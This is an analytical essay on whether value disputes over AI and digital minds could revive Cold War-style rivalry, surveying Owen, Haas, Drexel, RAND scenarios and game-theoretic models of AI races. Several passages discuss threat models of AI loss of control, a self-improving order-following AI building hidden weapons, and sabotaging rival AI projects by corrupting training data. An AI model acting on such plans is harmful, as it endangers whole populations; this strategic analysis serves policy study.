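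States in such a rivalry look for converts abroad and give friendly governments money, weapons or technology to keep them in power. They also try to make their own system work visibly better, so that people elsewhere want to copy it. Neither side has to defeat the other's army. But during the Cold War, the superpowers' support for friendly governments contributed to millions of deaths in countries such as Korea, Vietnam and Angola.

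### Why states promote their own kind of government

In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2011), the American political scientist John Owen studied more than 200 cases since 1510 in which one state used force to change or preserve another's form of government. He found that they fall into three clusters. From the 1520s to the 1680s, European rulers tried to impose Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist governments on one another. From the 1760s to the 1850s, the rival systems were republics, constitutional monarchies and absolute monarchies. From the 1910s to the 1980s, they were communism, fascism and liberal democracy. States fought many other wars, but seldom to change a regime.

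Owen's explanation starts with networks of believers who work across borders, such as the Jesuits or the Socialist International. When a revolution or war breaks out, these networks press people in many countries to take sides. The political scientist Mark Haas describes two resulting fears in his *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (2012). A government worries that citizens who share a foreign rival's ideology will try to overthrow it, and it expects the rival to stay hostile for as long as that ideology lasts. Replacing the rival's regime with a like-minded one would remove both worries. But the attempt frightens the rival, making both states less safe in the short run. Haas calls this an "ideological security dilemma".

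A movement to free digital minds could become one of these networks. If activists in the permissive state took money from the strict state, their government might start to treat every campaigner as a foreign agent. The government might also support the strict state's opposition in return.

Owen thinks contests between political systems end when a state with one system clearly outperforms states with the others. Britain, a constitutional monarchy that reformed gradually, had built the largest empire in history by the 1860s, and other powers imitated it. Communism lost its appeal as the Soviet Union fell behind in the 1970s and 1980s. Haas notes that a contest can also fade because governments have become more popular or better at repression and so no longer fear their own citizens.

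AI could increase or reduce governments' fear that a rival's ideology will inspire rebellion at home. Persuasive foreign chatbots might increase it, while software that scans every message might reduce it. If every government could reliably prevent a rebellion, rivals might care less about each other's ideologies, but the control needed to prevent rebellion would harm dissidents.

States can also favour their own kind of government without using force. In *How pluralistic liberalism can protect democracy* (2024), Owen compares great powers to beavers, which build dams to make their surroundings suit them. After 1945 the United States and its allies set up international institutions that made democracies more secure, and their wealth made democracy attractive. The Soviet Union tried to shape the world in its own favour and had clearly failed by the 1980s. Owen thinks China and Russia are now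 trying again, for example by ranking national development above individual rights at the UN. He suggests that the world might settle into two overlapping orders, one favouring democracies and the other autocracies. This might slow economic growth but make it easier for democracies to survive.

### Does ideology or power decide who sides with whom?

Haas argues that the further apart two governments' ideologies are, the more likely each is to see the other as a threat. The Russian tsars had strong military reasons to ally with republican France, and eventually did, but they resisted for years because they feared that the association would spread subversive ideas at home.

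Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, would stress that last step. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within weeks of Hitler's invasion in 1941. In 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Mao Zedong's China, then one of the world's most radical communist states, because both governments feared the Soviet Union. Realists can even explain regime promotion without ideology. If a government installed by a foreign army usually becomes an ally of the country that sent it, installing one is a way to gain power.

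That reply doesn't explain Owen's clusters well. States have always wanted allies, yet they imposed regimes mostly when people in many countries disagreed about the best form of government. But Haas concedes that strong enough threats can override ideology, and that he has struggled to say how strong they must be. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021) he points to two factors: how vulnerable each regime is to change at home, and how their ideologies differ.

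Ideology seems to affect whom a government fears and how long it hesitates, but a severe common danger can lead enemies to cooperate. For two states with conflicting values, that danger might be an AI system that neither could control.

### Khrushchev's "peaceful coexistence"

In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his party that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. Communist doctrine had long held that it was, but a nuclear war would have destroyed both sides. His policy of "peaceful coexistence" applied to relations between states, but the contest of ideas would go on, and he expected to win it. The Soviet economy was growing fast, and in 1957 Soviet engineers put the first satellite into orbit. In 1961 the party promised to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970. Khrushchev also promised to support "wars of national liberation"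 against colonial rule.

American officials expected the opposite result. George Kennan, the diplomat behind the policy of containment, had predicted in 1947 that Soviet power would mellow or break up if the West held it in check. The United States also tried to win the comparison with foreign aid, exhibitions of American kitchens and cars, and the race to the Moon.

The superpowers remained in danger under Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary. In 1962 Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly to protect its new communist government, and nearly caused the war he wanted to avoid. Mao thought the policy betrayed communism, and their quarrel helped to split the communist world. Khrushchev had also made economic performance the test of the two systems. By 1970 Soviet output per person was still less than half the American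 level, but it took decades to become plain that the Soviet system had failed this test.

Two states with conflicting AI could promise peaceful coexistence, as Khrushchev did. The promise would probably be weakest where his was, in small countries that change sides. If a neighbour of the permissive state freed its digital minds and asked the strict state for protection, each government would have to choose between supporting its allies and keeping its promise.

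### The Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet Union later accepted an agreement that helped let Western ideas in. On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states signed the Final Act of a conference in Helsinki. The Act was politically but not legally binding. The signatories accepted one another's borders as inviolable, though they could still change them peacefully by agreement, and promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. They also promised to respect human rights, and to make it easier for divided families to meet and for people to get foreign newspapers.

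The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mainly wanted the West to accept the borders set after the Second World War. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured nervous colleagues that the government would still control its domestic affairs. Western European governments pushed hardest for the human-rights text. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, expected little from it, and critics such as Ronald Reagan accused President Gerald Ford of abandoning Eastern Europe.

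The Final Act mattered more than either Gromyko or Reagan expected. Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents soon cited the Final Act in their own manifesto, Charter 77. Western diplomats could regularly raise the cases of political prisoners at follow-up conferences.

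But the promises did little to protect the people who relied on them. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Orlov, and by 1982 they had arrested or exiled so many members that the group disbanded. Historians still disagree about how much Helsinki contributed to the collapse of communism in 1989, compared with economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force in Eastern Europe.

The strict state could attempt a similar exchange. It would recognise the permissive state's data centres as lawful, and the permissive state would sign general language about the welfare of digital minds that it might consider harmless. The language would matter only if people inside the permissive state could find out what happened in the data centres and publish it. Orlov's group learned of abuses from the victims. Digital minds might have no way to contact such a group, and a government that scanned every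 message could break up the group before it published anything.

### Drexel's case that AI is such a contest

Bill Drexel, an American researcher on technology and rivalry with China, argued in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that AI has reopened a Cold War-style contest between rival systems. His main evidence in the report, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the prestige of Cold War technology. People around the world took the first Soviet satellite and the American moon landing as signs of which system worked better, though neither brought direct military or economic benefits.

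Drexel expects AI to raise moral questions of similar weight in four areas. He rated how much influence the United States and China have over each area, and how likely they are to cooperate on it.

| Area | Examples of questions | American and Chinese influence | Prospects for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Who answers for a killing by an autonomous weapon? | Medium | Low |
| State power | How closely may a government watch and censor its citizens? | High | Negligible |
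| Bioethics | How far may parents or armies alter human genes? | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risk | How should states prevent AI accidents and loss of control? | Medium | Medium-low |

He thinks cooperation is least likely on state power because the Chinese government is the main customer for surveillance and censorship tools, and neither government has an incentive to compromise. He also considers the two countries' moral views too far apart for genetics to become a shared project, the way space exploration sometimes did during the Cold War. The four areas depend on the same technology, so a policy in one affects the others. For example, American restrictions on chip exports are partly about weapons but also affect medical research.

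The diplomacy of 2026 mostly fits these ratings. The two governments agreed first on a channel for AI incidents, which falls in the area where Drexel saw the best prospects, and announced nothing on surveillance or genetic enhancement. The November understanding about humans in military decisions went a little further than he had expected. His list doesn't cover disputes about digital minds, because he set aside questions about nonhuman intelligence as theoretical.

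In 2025 Drexel concluded that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority, because a China with nearly equal AI would drag standards down. A year later he put less weight on technical superiority. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) distinguishes three ways the rivalry might determine the values AI spreads.

Under "breakaway dominance", the country with the best technology spreads its values as a by-product, as Britain did after it industrialised. Drexel doubts that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

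Under "encoded values", each country builds its values into its products and gets other people to use them. Drexel's example shows that technology doesn't reliably carry its inventors' values. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship, with help from American companies. Drexel also admits that American AI may weaken democracy at home, for example by spreading fake videos and extreme content.

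Under "emergent control regimes", rivals gradually build shared rules, and the country that proposes workable ones gains influence. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power. The offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look generous, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad.

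Drexel thinks all three of his models could apply at once and that Washington pays too much attention to dominance. He wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. His advice assumes that the American answers are the ones worth spreading, and a Chinese strategist could accept the same models but recommend spreading China's answers instead.

### American exports and Chinese open models

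Both governments already have programmes to promote their AI abroad. On 23 July 2025, the day he signed his order on "woke AI", President Trump signed another to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as education and farming. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The order's stated aims include spreading American technology, standards and governance models worldwide and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, said the country needs leading open models "founded on American values".

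Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for open-source cooperation, help for developing countries with infrastructure and training, respect for national sovereignty, and a central role for the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the conference.

An American package is largely a service that the supplier can update, restrict or cut off, which gives the exporter more lasting leverage than an open-weight Chinese model does. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, Beijing can't recall it, and the importer has more freedom, including freedom to retrain the model with different values. A government that wants to avoid dependence may therefore prefer the Chinese offer, even if it dislikes the model's original values.

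Drexel notes that China also has a price advantage in poorer countries, while the United States has more allies and more experience with technology diplomacy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, urges the Chinese government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread cheap open-source AI through developing countries, at a loss if necessary. He calls this a "land-grabbing" approach. His proposal is not official policy, and it is more about market share than doctrine.

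An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), took up an analogy from the *New York Times* in which Americans treat advanced AI as a weapon to guard and China treats it as a power source to share and sell. The analogy flatters Beijing, which also treats AI as a matter of national security. But it works as an appeal to countries that want AI for development, much as "Atoms for Peace" did.

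The two governments don't oppose each other on everything. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Neither the American order nor the Chinese plan requires an importing country to have a particular form of government.

### The case that the rivalry is not about ideology

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the Cold War comparison is mistaken. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), he argued that digital competition had replaced ideology as the main force behind great-power rivalry. In *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option* (2024), he wrote that the Cold War superpowers fought proxy wars to spread their ideologies, but that changing a country's regime today would not give the winner better technology or a faster-growing economy. He argued that China would harm itself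 by concentrating on ideology while its rival concentrated on data and AI. He added that China's system depends on the leadership of its own Communist Party, so other countries can't adopt it as they once adopted communism.

Some American writers agree. Good Authority, a political science site, argues that China has had no coherent universal ideology to export since it began market reforms after Mao's death. Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's head of policy, and the writer Robert Kaplan deny that ideology is at the root of the rivalry. In a passage quoted in Hudson Institute's *American Values and Interests in Strategic Competition*, they warn of "potentially catastrophic results" from treating it as mainly ideological. On a realist view like theirs, a democratic China of the same size would still worry Washington.

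Official Chinese language has moved in the same direction. According to an interview published by Pekingnology (2026), Beijing now says that China's national rejuvenation and Trump's effort to "make America great again" can proceed in parallel and reinforce each other. Khrushchev, by contrast, openly predicted that capitalism would lose.

Beckley and Brands (2022) reply in *China’s Threat to Global Democracy* that a government can have ideological aims without a doctrine to export. They describe Chinese policy as "democracy prevention". Revolutions tend to spread, so the Chinese Communist Party feels safer if other autocrats stay in power. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, Xi told President Barack Obama that China was a target of similar revolts. They also say that China shields friendly autocrats from criticism at the UN and that by 2020 Chinese companies were selling or running surveillance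 systems in more than eighty countries.

Their evidence better supports a defensive aim than an effort to spread an ideology. Companies also sell cameras for profit, and many of the buyers already wanted to control their citizens. Yan gives a good reason to doubt that China is trying to spread its ideology, but he doesn't show that it is indifferent to how other countries govern themselves. The fear that Haas describes can cause trouble even if only one government is insecure.

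Much of this disagreement comes from treating "ideology" as one thing. *The Ideology Trap* (Jo and Weiss, 2026) separates a state's belief that its ideology suits everyone from its efforts to promote that ideology abroad. The two can change independently. The paper compares the Soviet Union under Stalin and Brezhnev with China under Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping, and concludes that there was no single Cold War and that today's China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways.

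Value questions about AI could make a pragmatic rivalry ideological. A government can think its political system suits only its own people and still decide that torturing a digital mind is wrong everywhere. If the United States or China reached that conclusion, it would have a universal doctrine, whatever its views on elections or Communist Party rule.

### RAND's "Cold War 2"

A report from the American research organisation RAND, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes a future of this kind among eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. RAND tested the scenarios in 26 expert interviews and chose them for the size of their effects, so they are not predictions.

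In "Cold War 2", both the United States and China develop AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military lead. Each country tries to deny the other chips and research, and to gain influence by making other countries dependent on its AI. Neither trusts the other enough to cooperate much on safety. Autonomous ships, aircraft and hacking tools make an accidental clash more likely. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AI development and unofficial talks between experts could reduce the danger.

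The scenario assumes that AGI stays too expensive for anyone else to develop. If it became cheap, another scenario in the study, "The Wild Frontier", would be more likely. Many governments, companies and criminals would then have AGI, and the world would no longer divide into two camps. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, which makes this more plausible, though running them at scale still takes a lot of computing power.

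The rivals in "Cold War 2" want other countries' dependence more than their agreement, so the scenario is closer to Yan's view than to Khrushchev's. But dependence could spread values too. A country that had built its schools and courts around one side's AI might keep many of that side's answers to value questions because changing them would be expensive.

### Where the comparison fails

A "perfect analogy" would be a contradiction in terms, as the historian David Hackett Fischer put it in a remark quoted in USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*. But at least three differences from the Cold War could change how this rivalry goes.

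The United States and China trade far more than the Cold War blocs did. Their annual trade grew from $2 billion in 1979 to $636 billion in 2017, according to a roundtable of scholars, *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?* They have since imposed tariffs and export restrictions on each other, but Zhang (2026) argues that neither can fully isolate itself without heavy costs to its own economy and the world's. The strict state might therefore find that it had bought phones, medicines or software made by the digital minds it wanted to free. It could use trade as leverage, but a boycott would hurt its own citizens too.

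Many other countries use both sides' systems. Some countries also took technology from both sides in the Cold War, when India, for example, built steel plants with Soviet, British and West German help. AI makes mixing easier, because a country can get different parts of one system from different suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has agreed to host a large data centre project with OpenAI and other American companies, while one of its universities has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Such countries are hard to count as converts to either side's values. They can also play the two suppliers off against each other and demand control over the values in the systems they buy. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington offer AI that is compatible with democracy without unnecessarily restricting other countries' choices.

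AI can also make decisions inside another society. During the Cold War, American radio stations broadcast to Eastern Europe and Soviet publishers sent cheap books to Africa, but listeners and readers still decided what to do with the ideas. An imported AI system might decide which families get housing, which messages the police read, or whether a company may delete a digital mind. A country could then apply a foreign answer to a value question thousands of times a day, even if none of its officials or citizens had adopted that answer. Rival states would then compete partly for contracts to supply AI systems, rather than only to persuade people.

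A contest over digital minds might favor the worse system, which weakens the usual hope that the better side wins an ideological competition. If welfare rules slowed the strict state's software, the permissive state would look richer and more successful, and other countries might copy it. During the Cold War, people could compare shops in East and West Berlin, and those who lived under communism could say what was wrong with it. The digital minds whose mistreatment helped the permissive state succeed might have no way to object.

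## When would the disagreement end in war or in one state's dominance?

Rivals can compete for influence for decades without fighting each other as long as each can recover from a loss. If a third country adopts the permissive state's rules on digital minds, the strict state can hope that an election or a revolution will reverse the decision. That hope fades if the permissive state seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The permissive state could then apply its answer everywhere, and lock-in might make that answer permanent.

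A government might accept a greater risk of war to prevent a longer-lasting loss. Suppose the strict state expects a rival's rules to last thirty years in the countries it loses. If a dominant rival could enforce the same rules for three thousand years, a government that cared equally about every year would consider the loss a hundred times worse. It might then see a war as justified that would have looked absurd over a thirty-year loss. Few governments think this way, because voters and party rivals judge leaders over a few years. But a religious government might, and so might one that had told its AI advisers to value distant generations as much as the present one.

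It also matters who would dominate. Britain let the United States overtake it as the leading power without a war, yet fought Germany twice. Shared values probably helped keep the peace with the United States, but it was also an ocean away, while Germany had built a battle fleet across the North Sea.

### Why the first attacker might win

Intent alignment could make this problem worse, because a government's AI would attack if told to. Suppose several governments control systems that follow orders and can improve themselves. The first government to build one might have been able to stop the others, perhaps by hacking their laboratories, but its leaders held back because this could start a nuclear war. Any of these governments can now order its system to build hidden robot factories, use them to become more capable, and attack once it has a weapon that nobody can stop. Causing one disaster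 is easier than preventing every possible one, so the first to attack probably wins. Each government therefore has a reason to attack before another does, even if all of them would prefer peace, and the danger grows with the number of governments involved.

One objection is that if a surprise attack could defeat every rival, the first government with that power could have used it to stop the others from arming. But leaders may put off a risky act until only a bloodier one would work. The argument's assumption that attack beats defence is more doubtful. It may be true of engineered diseases but is less obvious for hacking or drones, where defenders would have AI too. Advisers on all sides could also warn that an attack would end in disaster.

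Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them to destroy another. But the argument for attacking first assumes that the victim can't retaliate, and several of these states have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on retaliation. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A strike makes sense only if the gain from success is greater than

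(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

For example, let D be 100 and I be 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the gain has to exceed about 12 to justify it, and if the chance is 10%, the gain has to exceed 910. A government that believed it was rescuing billions of digital minds might value the gain very highly, but the gain needed to justify a strike rises without limit as the chance of success approaches zero.

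The paper contrasts this with a race to build AGI, in which it assumes the winner dominates completely. The loser couldn't retaliate, so waiting wouldn't make a government any safer.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A government that expected to lose such a race might attack before its rival finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. They distinguish two advantages a state might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue most adversaries but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly" would let it escape retaliation too, for example by locating every enemy submarine.

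Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no great power would wait quietly for a rival to gain an AI monopoly. It would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then bribe insiders to corrupt the training data, hack the cooling systems of data centres, and finally bomb them. Defending against all this would be difficult, because building a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies could still get inside. Each state should therefore expect others to disable any attempt at dominance, and so should not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

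*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper suggests that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

Preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, has tempted governments before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, even though the Soviet Union was an ideological enemy that was sure to end the American nuclear monopoly. But the United States had few bombs at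 first, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. These cases suggest that hostile values and a shrinking military advantage are not enough to cause a war.

Sabotage would be a less stable deterrent if the two states also disagreed about digital minds. The strict state might hack a data centre because it feared a superweapon, or because it objected to how its rival treated the software there. If the permissive state didn't know which, it wouldn't know what concession would stop the attacks. Inspectors could confirm that a site was training nothing dangerous and still find the treatment the strict state objected to. Bombing the site would also destroy the minds the strict state wanted to protect, which would defeat that aim unless copies existed elsewhere or the state thought their lives were worse than not existing.

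*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects the idea of great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI.

### Do both sides prefer restraint?

Restraint may be easier to achieve than one would expect from the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and they would have cut corners on safety to win. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow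 their own democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but would race if it expected the other to. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* if it holds back and 1 + *q* if it races. It should hold back whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The worse a race would be, the less trust the two sides need. Katzke and Futerman therefore think imperfect verification could be enough, especially since such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

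However, this assumes that states seek only security. A strict state that wanted to end the mistreatment of digital minds everywhere might rate winning the race alone at 15 instead of 2. Racing would then be its best choice whatever its rival did. If the permissive state felt the same way about spreading its own answer, both would race and get 1, although each would have gotten 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

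In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them develops AGI. If the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived risks of moving faster, both countries tend to accelerate. If the risks seem to outweigh that benefit, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

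In the model, the loser still gets a positive payoff because it can adopt the winner's technology. A loser that hated what the winner would do with its power might instead get a payoff well below zero. A conflict over values therefore widens the gap between winning and losing and makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Values can also enter the calculation unnoticed. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The government goes ahead because the example treats Chinese dominance as equal to human extinction. "Better dead than Red", a Cold War slogan that Hendrycks and his co-authors recall, expressed a similar judgement about communism. Americans who expected China to rule much as they would wouldn't rate its dominance as equal to extinction.

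### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A state might become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives two tentative arguments that a leading country could do so through economic growth alone.

The first concerns what happens when AI and robots can do all work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy got larger, so that a bigger economy grew faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which output after time *t* is

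Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Two blocs might start with 60% and 40% of world output and not trade or copy each other's technology. By the time the larger bloc had grown tenfold, the smaller one would have grown only two and a half times, and the larger bloc's share would have risen to 86%. By the time the larger bloc had grown a hundredfold, the smaller one would be about three times as rich as when it started but almost irrelevant, with only 2% of world output.

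This requires output to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks such rapid growth is plausible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

One objection Davidson considers is that the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

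No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to learn to build the chipmaking machines that now come from the Netherlands. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level in every country, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If economies were doubling every year or faster, output would soon recover.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by selling AI services abroad, and German factories might build the new robots. To keep the technology from spreading, Washington would have to block profitable sales and keep foreign spies out of every laboratory. Davidson thinks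 a government would do this only if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance of democracies was determined to outgrow authoritarian countries. The small gap between Chinese and American models suggests that stopping the spread would be hard.

Capturing the sun's energy may matter more for lock-in. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would control nearly all the energy in the solar system. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could capture more than 90% of the sun's energy, since others would try to stop it. But even dividing the energy in proportion to economic size could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once it ran out of things to invent and others caught up. If it had already claimed 90% of the sun's energy, they could never catch up.

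Both arguments leave out military intervention. A rival that saw its share of the world economy shrinking to 2% would have to decide whether to fight while it still could.

### When early leads last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models the same question in more detail. A leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can affect the others. For example, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more chips. Copying and wear narrow the gaps. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

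In about 20% of runs the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which means it grew about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the economies were diverging, but after twenty years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to new technology, extreme gaps appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

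Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the extreme cases, where having better AI directly helped the leader improve it faster. In the other 4%, the gap came almost entirely from a slower loop in which the leader spent its extra income on more hardware.

Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's access to chips, supplies and infrastructure once its income was five times the follower's. At its strongest, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the runs with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A follower that fears self-improving AI therefore has a strong reason to act before it knows whether it needs to, when a mistaken attack is most likely.

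These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the strength of self-improvement. The simulations sampled that range evenly, and about five-eighths of its values made a lead self-reinforcing. If most real technologies turn out to be easy to copy, extreme gaps will be much rarer than in the simulations. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of the AI, and it leaves out alliances. Its more useful result is that a lead of a few months could either fade or grow enormously, and a government may be unable to tell which in time.

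### The first AI project as a world government

A research project could also gain dominance without setting out to rule anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and will probably give the final say to the project's own governing board. If the system then improves itself rapidly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then in effect be a world government unless it chose to hand power back.

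Whether one AI project could dominate the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project depends on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could take it over. Other countries could threaten a national project with war, or refuse to sell it parts for making chips, until it shared its model. A consortium that included the main chipmaking countries would be harder to resist.

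The outcome of a value dispute would depend on who sat on the board. The board's answer on digital minds would apply to everyone, and the minds themselves would probably have no vote. Forethought recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary agreement, so that members would have to renegotiate the terms later. It is reluctant to give authoritarian countries formal power, but countries outside the project might steal the model or attack. To discourage this, it wants those countries to receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

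### Would nuclear weapons still protect a weaker state?

These routes to dominance are less likely to succeed if the losing side can still destroy its rival's cities. James Fearon argues that it probably could in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are unlikely.

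A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. AI could improve the simulations, but leaders would have no real data to check them against. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and move weapons at random.

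Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a state could instead deliver a nuclear weapon by underwater drone or smuggle a small bomb into a city in advance. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of a nuclear-powered torpedo. He makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, a possibility he considers fanciful.

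Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a country's deterrent for a while, and that the race to restore it would also be dangerous. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to worry about that period. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could repair them. Fearon's cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys, might take less time, but a state would have to anticipate the threat.

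*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if every arsenal survives, a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, so they might let AI decide when to launch. Several countries have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but the paper is less confident that every nuclear power will ensure this. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race.

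On balance, Fearon's argument suggests that a well-prepared nuclear power is unlikely to be conquered. The roughly 185 countries without nuclear weapons are less safe. A state with subnuclear dominance could impose its answers on many of them and leave its nuclear rivals alone. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent economic decline. A strict state whose share of world output fell to 2% could still protect digital minds at home, but it would have almost no influence over how anyone else treated them.

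### Bidding with the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons also change how a conflict is decided. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side willing to accept the most wins. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, but the United States can't safely invade it because Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than Americans care about removing him.

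A state can prevail over a stronger rival if it values the disputed prize more. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 90 for each side, while a state that gives way would lose only the prize. A state that values the prize at 10 should give way once the risk of war passes 10%, because at 10% a 90% chance of gaining 10 equals a 10% chance of losing 90. A state that values the prize at 30 can hold out until the risk reaches 25%, so it would outlast the first state even if the first had ten times as many tanks.

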